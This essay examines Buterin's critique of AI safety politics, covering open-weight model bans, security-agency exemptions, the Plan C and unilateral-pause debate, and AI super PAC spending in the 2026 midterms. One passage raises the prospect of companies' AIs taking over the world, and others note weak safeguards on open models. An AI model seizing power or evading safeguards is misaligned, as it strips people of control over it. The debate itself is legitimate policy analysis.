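No US law bans open-weight models. The closest thing to a serious attempt was probably a bill Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 to prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology, which critics read as covering downloads of Chinese models. It did not become law. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that, as of mid-October 2026, the government had also not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List for copying American models. Officials relied on narrower measures, such as limits on what the government itself may buy.

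Later proposals were milder than the talk in July. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November the administration was considering whether to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Reuters described the plan as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions, in a story carried by ChinaTechNews as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The House committees, which had made the most alarming case against Chinese models, organised their recommendations under headings such as "Build the American Alternative" and "Know What Is Running", none of which mentions a ban.

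Federal controls in 2026 were in some ways stricter for closed models than for open ones. In June, government action led Anthropic to shut off access to Fable, a closed model, within days of its release. The government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, and MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that it should cover them. Officials may find it easier to regulate a company that can still withdraw its product. If so, the weakness of open-model safeguards has so far made these models harder to restrict, which is roughly the reverse of what Buterin predicted.

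Even without an American ban, the strongest open models might disappear if China restricted foreign access to its most advanced models. The House committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered doing so. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, and in the same speech he called for laws and monitoring to keep AI secure.

### Who would push for one

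The push to restrict open models in 2026 came mainly from officials worried about China. Some feared cyberattacks, and others feared that American companies would become dependent on cheap Chinese technology, as they had with Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones. Disappointment with safeguards was only part of the reason, and AI safety campaigners don't seem to have led the push. Alexander, who knows that movement well, wrote that most of its organisations had stayed "quietly neutral" and that he knew of none that made open weights central to its activism.

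He does expect a ban eventually, but for a different reason. He thinks governments rarely act before a disaster and tend to overreact afterwards, so the first serious attack with an open model will do more to bring about a ban than any campaign. The South Korean bank breaches were a small test of this. The US government responded with a possible disclosure rule, but the banks were not American, and an attack on several large US banks might well have led to a harsher response.

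Buterin therefore has good grounds for saying that safeguards on open models are weak, and the events of September showed that those models are now capable enough for the weakness to matter. FLI's papers also support him on the narrower point that people who expect safeguards to fail start looking for ways to keep the most dangerous weights private. His prediction that this would lead to a general ban on open models is still conjecture. Congress has shown little interest in a ban, hundreds of companies would fight it, and FLI has not campaigned for it. The prediction will be easier to judge if Congress makes safety tests mandatory, because someone will then have to decide what happens to an open model that fails.

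## Whether AI safety politics concentrates power in states or one company

Besides a ban on open models, Buterin fears that governments may exempt their own security agencies from AI rules, and that safety campaigners may back one company they trust until it dominates everyone else. Guarding against both is hard because a state strong enough to restrain every AI company can also exempt itself.

### Exemptions for security agencies

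Two leaks support Buterin's view that security agencies can themselves be dangerous. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, although the Soviet Union had signed a treaty against biological weapons. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England with a hacking tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Rules for private laboratories and software companies would not have prevented either incident.

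The European Union's AI Act contains the kind of exemption he means. It does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it can cover private contractors as well as armies and intelligence agencies. Because that purpose must be exclusive, a company that also sells the system to civilian customers has to comply with the Act, and so does a police force that takes over a system from an intelligence agency.

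The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act exempted only military AI, and national governments added the exemption for national security while they negotiated the final text. They had a legal argument, since the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Safety campaigners don't seem to have caused this change. FLI spent the same period trying to extend the Act to general-purpose models. But governments write the laws that campaigners ask for, and they used this one to protect their own agencies.

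American rules follow the same pattern. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI left military and intelligence uses to a separate memorandum. The White House budget office then told federal agencies how to manage AI risks, but excluded national security systems, and the Trump administration kept that exclusion when it replaced the guidance in 2025. Military and intelligence agencies still faced some limits, such as a requirement in the policy accompanying Biden's memorandum that humans stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the executive branch set those limits on itself and could withdraw them.

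MEXC's version of Buterin's claim, that governments "often" grant such exemptions, is therefore well supported. Malwa's version, that they "inevitably" do, goes too far, because the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 mainly binds armies, and international inspectors visit military sites to check compliance. Governments accepted this because the treaty was about their own weapons from the start and because each wanted to inspect the others. An AI treaty could work the same way if states came to fear one another's AI more than they valued their own.

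An exemption for a security agency widens the gap between the agency and everyone else, since civilian developers have to slow down and the agency does not, even though the exemption gives it no new power. This criticism applies less to FLI than to a group that campaigns only for rules on companies, because FLI's proposed treaty on autonomous weapons is aimed at armies and its 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence with no exception for governments.

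### What Washington did in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Export controls let the government act quickly because the 2018 law behind them exempts officials from the usual duties to consult the public and defend their decisions in court.

An executive order the same month called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but it disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice. A company can refuse a voluntary review, but after June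 it has to consider how officials might respond.

The outcome resembles some of what FLI had asked for. In its second open letter of 2023, FLI called for licensing, and in a March 2025 paper it proposed export controls on models that could help with catastrophic attacks. There is no sign that either document persuaded the administration, and the president has dismissed warnings about AI as exaggerated. Officials probably worried more about hacking, since Anthropic itself had judged one of its models too dangerous for general release that spring. Still, years of warnings from campaigners and companies may have made it easier for officials to justify intervening.

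A measure is authoritarian, in the sense relevant here, if officials can act without published rules and nobody else can stop them. By that standard the June order was a bad sign. The framework is no better, because the public can't tell what a model has to do to pass. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Early access could also give security agencies several weeks with a powerful model before anyone outside can prepare for it. But the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, and the companies remain private and free to object, so the system has so far been more arbitrary than authoritarian.

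FLI's 2024 proposal was more open to challenge because it relied on government-approved auditors and a stated test, which a company could at least read and dispute. The June episode shows that a government can acquire much of the power of a licensing system without adopting the safeguards campaigners wanted, so it isn't evidence that FLI's preferred rules would be authoritarian.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

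Campaigners more clearly influenced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the Sanders and Casar bill that Sanders previewed at FLI's Washington assembly. The Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, attacked the ban in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). If the magazine is right that the precursor traits cover today's AI, the ban has a serious flaw. A law that forbids much of what an industry already does can't be enforced against everyone, so officials end up choosing whom to pursue. They could go after a critic of the government and leave its friends alone. The new department would also need to find hidden training runs, probably by inspecting data centres and tracking chips,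 and it could misuse that information.

The bill's supporters have a good answer to part of this objection. Sanders and Casar put their proposal before an elected legislature, where opponents can amend or reject it, whereas the Commerce Department acted on its own authority. A ban that applied equally to every company would also prevent any of them from dominating the rest. The sponsors may also accept a weaker measure, since Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would restrict less existing AI if its drafters define "recursive self-improvement" carefully.

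It is therefore reasonable to warn that officials might enforce the bill in an authoritarian way, but "authoritarian" poorly describes how its sponsors are trying to pass it. If the ban did not bind the government's own laboratories, the Pentagon could continue while companies had to stop, and the law would create the state monopoly that Buterin's objection to exemptions implies.

### Alexander's case for keeping Plan C open

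The fear that safety advocates will back one company became the subject of active dispute on 31 October, when Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defended a strategy that depends on good companies staying ahead. He began with a choice between two kinds of plan, adapted from the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

Plan A, Alexander's first choice, is a global pause in AI development, ideally for decades. Researchers would use the time to work on *alignment*, which means getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. Plan C applies if governments and companies fail to agree on a pause and the race goes on. The companies that take alignment seriously would then stop together for as long as their joint lead lasted, study alignment, and release a superintelligence just before their rivals caught up. Alexander calls this "burning the lead". He wants them to wait until the last moment because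 AI systems close to superintelligence could help with the research.

He admits that Plan C is dangerous but thinks it is hard to find a better plan for a world without a global pause. According to Alexander, most people in AI safety assumed before 2023 that they would have to rely on something like Plan C. After ChatGPT made the public more aware of AI, they put more effort into seeking a global pause. He now thinks they have gone too far, and that people newer to AI safety either haven't heard of Plan C or think it is an industry trick.

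He criticizes the strict form of SURA, which treats it as the only ethical course. As he defines it, a company that cares about alignment must stop even if its rivals continue. Its employees must resign, even if they work on safety and think their employer is better than the others. A country that cares about alignment must restrict AI even if China does not.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, reconstructed Alexander's argument before attacking it. Alexander thinks a global pause is unlikely, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on carrying out Plan C well. If the most careful people leave the most careful companies, he argues, they reduce that chance while raising the odds of a pause only slightly, if at all.

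Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a global pause is 10% and that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with one. Without a pause, the chance of survival is 40% if careful companies lead the race and 20% if they drop out. If the careful companies stay in, the overall chance of survival is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 45%. If they drop out, campaigners would have to raise the chance of a pause from 10% to about 36% to match that.

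If alignment is so difficult that careful companies have a 5% chance of success under Plan C, and careless ones 2%, then quitting only has to raise the chance of a pause from 10% to 13% to break even. Much of the disagreement over SURA is about how hard alignment is. The calculation also counts only whether humanity survives. It leaves out who would hold power afterwards, which is Buterin's main concern here.

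### Buterin's objection to Plan C

Buterin published his reply four weeks later. He has admired Alexander since his teens, and he argues largely from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s. He takes from them a version of the Golden Rule in which people treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

One of those essays calls a weapon symmetric if it works equally well for good and bad people, as violence does, and asymmetric if it favours the side that is right, as logical debate does under fair conditions. Buterin applies this distinction to Plan C, treating a lead in AI as a symmetric weapon because reckless companies can race for one just as well as careful ones. A plan that depends on the lead will therefore turn out well only if the right company happens to win.

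He also doubts that people can tell who the right company is. His example is the "block size war", a long fight among Bitcoin's supporters over how much data each block of transactions should hold. He quotes a Chinese podcast that describes the worst conflicts as collisions between two things that are both right, and he suspects that most conflicts are like this. If so, someone who shows no mercy to opponents they think are wrong may be destroying something as valuable as what they defend, and outsiders will find it hard to tell their conviction from selfishness.

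Buterin summarizes Plan C fairly. In his summary, the plan starts with the careful companies, of which there may be only one, racing to widen their lead. Alexander does want these companies "as far in the lead as possible", although he would much prefer a global pause.

Some press coverage made the plan sound more aggressive. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes a Plan C in which the leaders push for a worldwide halt and distribute the gains later. Neither step is in Alexander's definition or in Buterin's summary. Alexander's version ends when the AI is released, so it leaves open the most political question, whether rivals would be allowed to continue. A company whose AI was far ahead of every other could make that decision, whatever it had intended at the start.

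### What happens if several companies follow Plan C

Buterin tests this behavior by asking what would happen if every group acted the same way. Several companies might each believe they are the responsible one. In EconoTimes' account of his argument, each would then see the others' faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat, even though all claimed to be protecting the public. Pressure to keep a lead would reward secrecy, and each company would trust fewer people.

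Suppose company A leads, B is one month behind it, and C is six months behind it. If A and B trust each other, they can both stop for about five months before C catches up with B. If A trusts nobody, it can stop for only one month before B overtakes it. A might decide that one month is too short for useful research and keep racing to lengthen its lead. B and C could reason the same way, so nobody would pause.

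The pause gets longer as more companies join. Once every serious developer has joined, nobody is left to catch up and the pause no longer has to end on a particular date, which makes it Plan A. The two plans are therefore less separate than Alexander's labels suggest, and by Buterin's test, the best agreement is the largest one that companies and governments can make.

Alexander could accept all of this, because he also wants the largest possible agreement. He is addressing what a careful company should do after the others have refused. Buterin's test works best against people who give up on agreement too early, or whose preparations for a race make agreement harder. For example, a company that visibly tries to widen its lead will have trouble persuading Beijing that it wants a mutual pause.

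### Large and small coalitions

Buterin thinks the Bay Area's AI thinkers have moved from a "large-coalition" outlook to a "small-coalition" one. He seems to mean that they once looked for arrangements most of humanity could join, and now look for the right few people to be in charge. He thinks this change led to both the open nationalism of some technology entrepreneurs and Alexander's gentler Plan C.

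EconoTimes reports that Buterin contrasts today's debates with the older ideals of open-source software, decentralised cryptography, and internet protocols that anyone can use without permission. Nobody had to decide who was trustworthy for those projects to work. He also complains that the leading companies' plans for sharing AI's wealth focus on their own countries. Someone in Nigeria or Indonesia would have no legal claim to a share, so it's unclear why they should want an American company to win.

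This also explains his sympathy for open-weight developers in China. American companies accuse some of them of *distillation*, training a model on a better model's answers. Buterin finds it hard to take the label "distillation attackers" seriously. If a few companies intend to control the most important technology in the world, outsiders have an understandable reason to copy it.

The larger a coalition is, the less its members may agree on, and a pause requires agreement on something quite specific. Open-source projects also let members who disagreed leave and build their own version, but an arrangement to prevent dangerous AI can't allow that, because a single defector might be enough to cause a disaster.

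### What Buterin proposes

Buterin devotes the last part of his essay to how he would pursue AI safety if he were more worried about superintelligence and more opposed to open weights than he is. One of his proposals, a "transparent sandbox", would physically split a model's weights between several jurisdictions so that no single organisation could hold the complete model. He had split the key to his own cryptocurrency wallet into two numbers on the same principle.

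Splitting a model is harder than splitting a key, because a wallet's owner joins the two numbers only when moving money, while a model uses its weights for every answer. The jurisdictions would have to exchange data constantly, which would slow the model down, and any of them could switch it off by withdrawing. Someone would also have to ensure that the developer kept no complete copy from training. This would be too expensive for ordinary products. For a handful of extremely dangerous models, the slowness and each participant's power to shut the model down might be acceptable, or even an advantage.

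He also wants cross-border oversight and wider distribution of d/acc's defensive tools. All of this would require governments to cooperate on a large scale, so his alternative to Plan C is political too, even if it gives no single participant control.

He presents SURA as one of several options for employees who think their company's work is too dangerous. They could also leave the field quietly or move to work that is entirely for social benefit. This is milder than the duty Alexander was attacking. But a quiet departure still removes a careful person from a careful company, so it doesn't answer Alexander's worry about who would remain.

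### The replies

In a reply to Buterin on X, Alexander accepts that careful companies may fail to agree on a pause but denies that the better side should then surrender. He doesn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, and he doesn't think a country should give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't want their candidates to drop out and hand Republicans the election.

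The election comparison supports Buterin's position more than Alexander's. A party that wins an election faces courts, a legislature and another election, which make a lesser evil easier to accept. The first company to build a superintelligence might face no comparable limits. Ukraine is a better example, since an army can defend a country without gaining power over the rest of the world. But a company racing to build superintelligence is not purely defensive, because its own product is part of the danger.

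In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes Alexander's comparisons and offers others. In one of them, Mexico's drug cartels plan to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens raises its own army to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels' plot, should reward the citizens' army or arrest its members too.

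Most people would arrest them, but the example assumes a government strong enough to do so. In Alexander's examples, no such authority exists, or it has failed. They partly disagree about whether any state or group of states could stop every company. People who think this is possible have little need for Plan C, but they need to worry about the state power it would take.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of SURA. In a better version, a leading company would stop its work on making AI more capable and move those staff to alignment and existing products. It would keep the staff together and resume training if nobody else stopped, which would answer Alexander's complaint that SURA has no plan for rivals who carry on. The company would lose only part of its lead, and would give others some evidence that it was not trying to dominate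 them.

Irving also disputes the assumption that a conditional deal between companies must be easier than a pause by one of them. A company can define its own pause to fit its teams, but in a conditional deal it has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing. Companies are not used to acting on such evidence.

Mowshowitz grants that Alexander's strongest point is the need to prepare for a world without a pause, but he thinks people need a very good reason to help build something that might kill everyone. He also doubts that moderate forms of SURA hurt Plan C, since resignations and public warnings can pressure all the companies. The two sides may disagree less in practice than they appear to.

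On Alexander's side, Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that safety takes money and time, so a company can monitor its models closely or delay a risky step only if it has a lead and "some degree of market power". If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect the argument.

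Here a supporter of AI safety openly defends part of what Buterin fears, and the economic argument is plausible. In a market with many equal rivals, a company that spends heavily on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. But the same argument supports regulation, because a law that made every company pay for the same precautions would remove the disadvantage, and no company would need market power to be careful.

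### Which safety advocates the objection fits

Anthropic is the company most likely to be cast as the trusted leader. In August a rumor spread that Dario Amodei had said Anthropic might become the only private company in the world. In *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*, the Chinese technology writer 瓦砾村夫 (2026) traced the rumor to the investor Gavin Baker, who had repeated on a podcast what people he trusted had told him. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, called it completely false and said that concentrated economic power was among the company's main worries. The article's headline presented the remark as fact, although the evidence for it is hearsay.

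Anthropic's conduct is better evidence. In October, its draft of a federal AI bill leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so many state laws. Any company would like a say in its own regulation, but Anthropic's reputation for caution gives it more influence over legislators who are looking for someone to trust.

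Many critics go further and call the industry's warnings a scheme to get governments to shut out competitors. Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), gives good reasons to reject this. The heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. Both points defend the motives of people who warn about AI, but Buterin's objection doesn't depend on bad motives, because Plan C can concentrate power even if everyone who follows it is sincere.

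The company might not keep the power it won, either. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Mowshowitz asks whether the AI companies' plans amount to letting their AIs take over the world "for the right reasons". He thinks most of the companies' leaders dislike the idea but have nothing better to offer. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligence, which is close to FLI's position.

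The objection does not apply well to FLI, which takes no money from AI companies, campaigns against the AI race, and treats Anthropic as an opponent. Its leaders signed a statement attacking the company in particular. FLI's one personal connection to Anthropic is Jaan Tallinn, a board member who led the company's first big funding round in 2021. FLI's AI Safety Index may also help Anthropic unintentionally, since the July 2025 edition gave the company the highest grade, though it was only a C+.

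Alexander's history of the movement also conflicts with the sequence Buterin described in March, from failed safeguards to one favoured company. Alexander remembers safety advocates relying on good companies before 2023, then moving away from the one-company solution and towards a global pause as political action began to look more promising. If they return to the one-company solution, it will most likely be because their campaigns have failed.

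### Competition without rules

Leaving AI companies alone would not necessarily keep power spread out. Douglas calls AI the most competitive market in the world, and the number of companies near the front supports his claim. But one company can still win, especially if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

Suppose the leader's AI takes six months to double in ability, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A rival follows the same path three months behind.

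| Month | Leader's ability | Rival's ability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 times |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 10.5 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 times |
| 11.25 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 times |
| 11.6 | 32 | 3.7 | 8.7 times |

The rival never falls more than three months behind, yet the leader's advantage grows from 1.4 times to almost nine times. If every doubling took six months, the advantage would stay at 1.4 times. In practice, chip shortages could slow the leader, and rivals could hire its staff or copy its methods. Nobody knows whether AI research will accelerate this sharply, but if it does, an open race could produce one dominant company even without the involvement of safety campaigners.

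Regulation can also favour large companies. Anthropic took in $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so a compulsory $10 million test would cost it less than a thousandth of that quarter's revenue. The same test would cost a company with $20 million in annual revenue half of that revenue. Legislators can avoid much of this by requiring tests only for the most capable models, as FLI has proposed, or by paying for the tests. They can also use competition law against a company that becomes too powerful, which would address Buterin's fear more directly than leaving the race unregulated.

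## Whether large political campaigns provoke a backlash

Buterin warned that political action with "big money pools" can easily set off a backlash, but he didn't say what a backlash would look like. Opponents might spend money of their own in response. The issue might become partisan, with one party for AI rules and the other against them. Or people might turn against a cause once they learn who pays for it. Each of these could happen without the others, and each would leave different evidence.

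| Kind of backlash | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Opponents spend more | Their donations rise after the campaign starts, and donors give the campaign as their reason |
| The issue becomes partisan | The gap between Democratic and Republican voters widens on the same poll question, most of all where the campaign was busiest |
| People distrust the cause | People who learn who funds a message find it less convincing than people who see the same message without that information |

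The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which both sides of the AI debate spent heavily. FLI was not one of the big spenders. As a charity, it can't support candidates, and its advertising campaign, budgeted at up to $8 million, is separate from the super PAC spending described here. But Buterin's warning is about large pools of money in general, so it should also apply to the AI industry's money.

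### Who spent what

The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists its main donors as Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million. Buterin had responded to a manifesto by Andreessen in 2023. The network has one arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

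Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, also has an arm for each party. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of that money was spent on elections. Two smaller groups on the same side are the Guardrails Alliance, which technology workers support, and Tomorrow Together, which also wants rules for data centres.

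In late September, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put the money from AI developers and a few key individuals at over $180 million. Two weeks later, Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million. These totals do not show that the industry outspent its critics by almost four to one, because the larger figure includes money from Anthropic, which funds the side that wants stronger rules. The larger figure also counts donations to political groups, whether or not the groups had spent them, while Curi's figure counts spending on races.

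Spending on candidates was much closer. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports $27.9 million for the industry's super PACs and $44.4 million for those that wanted stronger rules. The industry figure is probably too low, because it may include only spending in support of candidates. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which uses federal filings up to 11 November, shows that Leading the Future's two arms spent $27.9 million supporting candidates and another $8.2 million opposing one. Adding the $8.2 million brings Gage's total for both sides to about $80 million, close to the $79 million that Sataua reports from a separate tracker.

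On that reading, the industry spent about $36 million on candidates and its opponents spent about $44 million. Leading the Future could have spent more, since it had over $20 million left after the elections.

### Who moved first

The AI industry's election spending did provoke a backlash. Public First launched months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, said he donated to the safety side because of Leading the Future. He told Curi that politicians might keep quiet for fear of "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity". He had watched the crypto industry's money sway candidates in 2024 and didn't want that to happen again. Other donors gave Curi similar reasons.

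This is good evidence for the first kind of backlash, though in this case the industry's money provoked it. Leading the Future tried to discourage regulation but then faced opponents who outspent it.

Buterin could reply that the industry was itself reacting to campaigns for AI regulation. Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, his state's AI safety law. Campaigners had been asking for such laws for years, and FLI published its pause letter more than two years before the super PAC was launched. Without their efforts, the industry would have had less reason to organise.

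That is probably true, but it doesn't support a warning about large budgets in particular. FLI spent under $1 million on all its marketing in the year of the pause letter. Companies resist rules that would cost them money, however much money the rules' supporters have. Leading the Future also had a model unrelated to AI safety in Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which had shown in 2024 how to reward friendly candidates and punish critics. FLI's $8 million campaign began in February 2026, six months after Leading the Future launched, so it can't have caused the launch.

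Once both sides had money, they spent a large part of it on one seat. In June's Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores and Public First spent $15 million for him. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million in total, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Bores lost, but Leading the Future didn't get an opponent of regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

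### How the candidates fared

Candidates with super PAC money usually won their primaries. White's *Election results* assesses the combined primary spending of AI and crypto super PACs in 88 seats. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80, but those seats account for only about 72% of the money because the super PACs lost some of the most expensive contests.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. The table gives the results of seven races where AI groups had taken a side, drawn from Sataua's article and *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

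| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) from super PACs linked to Leading the Future | Lost to a Democrat, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) from Leading the Future | Lost to a Democrat, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) from Leading the Future in the primary; $612,000 against her from the Guardrails Alliance | Lost to a Democrat, 46.8% to 50.1% |
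| Florida, 25th district | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) from Public First; $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) from Leading the Future | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) from Public First in the primary | Lost to a Democrat |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) from Public First | Lost to a Democrat |
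| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) from Public First | Beat an independent, 50.3% to 43.7% |

The Democratic candidate won all six races that had one, whichever side of the AI debate had paid for the advertisements. Republicans backed by Public First lost in Florida and Alabama, and the Democrat backed by Leading the Future won in Florida. Party explains these results much better than AI money does. Democrats took both houses of Congress that night and flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats, including one in Kansas, where the party had not won a Senate race since 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

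The wave also makes the safety side's best record less impressive. Tomorrow Together and the Guardrails Alliance opposed eleven candidates between them, all of whom lost. A group that mainly attacked Republicans in 2026 was likely to do well even if its advertisements had no effect. Guardrails also opposed some Democrats, and contests between two Democrats would be a fairer test, because the national swing can't have decided them.

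### Why win rates say so little

Super PACs choose candidates for reasons related to the candidates' chances of winning. Some back near-certain winners, because a future member of Congress may remember the favour and because a win improves the super PAC's record. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026), it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went on candidates who lost.

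A super PAC may also spend heavily on an ally who is already likely to lose, which can make its money appear to have hurt the candidate. Graham received more than three times as much from pro-AI groups as any other candidate in the country. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, attributed this to the industry's desperation to keep its allies and did not consider her an outstanding champion of AI.

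A super PAC can help all its candidates equally and still seem to have wasted its money on the favourites and failed in all the close races. If its advertisements add two percentage points to any candidate's vote, ten candidates who would have got 60% without it win with 62%, and ten who would have got 46% lose with 48%.

Testing whether the money hurt Graham would require comparing her with similar Republicans who received none, to see whether she did worse than they did relative to polls taken before the advertising began. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, used the money against her by calling her "Data Center Darline". A backlash might work this way in a single race, but other Republicans without such a nickname also lost comparable seats.

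Experiments avoid the problem of selection because researchers randomly choose who sees a message. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), combined 49 field experiments on mail, phone calls and canvassing. Its best estimate of the effect on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. It found effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, by Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020), reported 59 experiments on television-style advertising, with about 34,000 people and 49 advertisements, most of them from the 2016 presidential race. An advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intention by about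 0.7 percentage points. The effects differed little between advertisements paid for by candidates and those paid for by outside groups.

If these results carry over to AI, a large campaign in a general election usually has very little effect. Donors who hope to decide control of Congress through spending would then be disappointed, but there would also be less reason to fear that voters will punish a cause for advertising. The experiments fit 2026 quite well. Both AI networks put most of their money into primaries, where persuasion seems to be easier, and the wave in the general election happened regardless.

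Other big spenders also did badly that night. Crypto super PACs spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, and he won. Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’*, adds that Elon Musk's pick lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. But a wealth tax in California was trailing, a result that favored the very rich. Much of the losing money had gone to Republicans in a Democratic year, which would have caused most of these defeats even if voters did not resent big donors.

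### How much AI mattered to voters

The evidence that voters disliked the industry is stronger than the evidence that they disliked its political spending. They rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters could name several factors, however, and *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more of them gave that weight to others, such as government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

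People who vote against a data centre are usually concerned about electricity, water, noise or land. A Gallup poll that the Campaign Legal Center cites found that 70% of Americans opposed having one built in their area, mainly because of its effects on the environment and their quality of life. People can hold that view without having an opinion about superintelligence. Safety campaigners gained from the anger over data centres in 2026, but most people voting on data-centre measures were not voting on FLI's main demand.

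### The revolt against Leading the Future

The clearest sign of distrust came from activists, employees and donors. QuitGPT, a campaign that had urged people to delete ChatGPT, brought together more than 50 grassroots organisations to ask politicians to refuse support from Leading the Future (LTF). QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* states its purpose openly: "There's no higher priority than making LTF toxic." The organisations include the climate group Sunrise and End Citizens United, which campaigns against big money in politics. The signatories include Senator Ed Markey and Representative Greg Casar, the co-sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence.

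The organisers objected partly to Leading the Future's size, singling it out as the largest AI super PAC, but they cared at least as much about who was paying and what the donors wanted. They objected to "the biggest Trump megadonors" and to an agenda of blocking state AI laws, and signers of the pledge do not have to refuse Public First's money. One member group, Voters of Tomorrow, complained more broadly about elections turning into "proxy wars between AI companies", which would cover Anthropic too. A politician whom Leading the Future would never have supported also gives up little by signing. Signing would mean more if candidates had turned down advertisements they badly needed, but a candidate can't stop a super PAC from buying them.

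Leading the Future had told the press that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but the second half never came. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff in June that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". Ten days earlier, OpenAI had said that no outside political group spoke for it. OpenAI employees had criticised the donation as an attempt by their leaders to block regulation.

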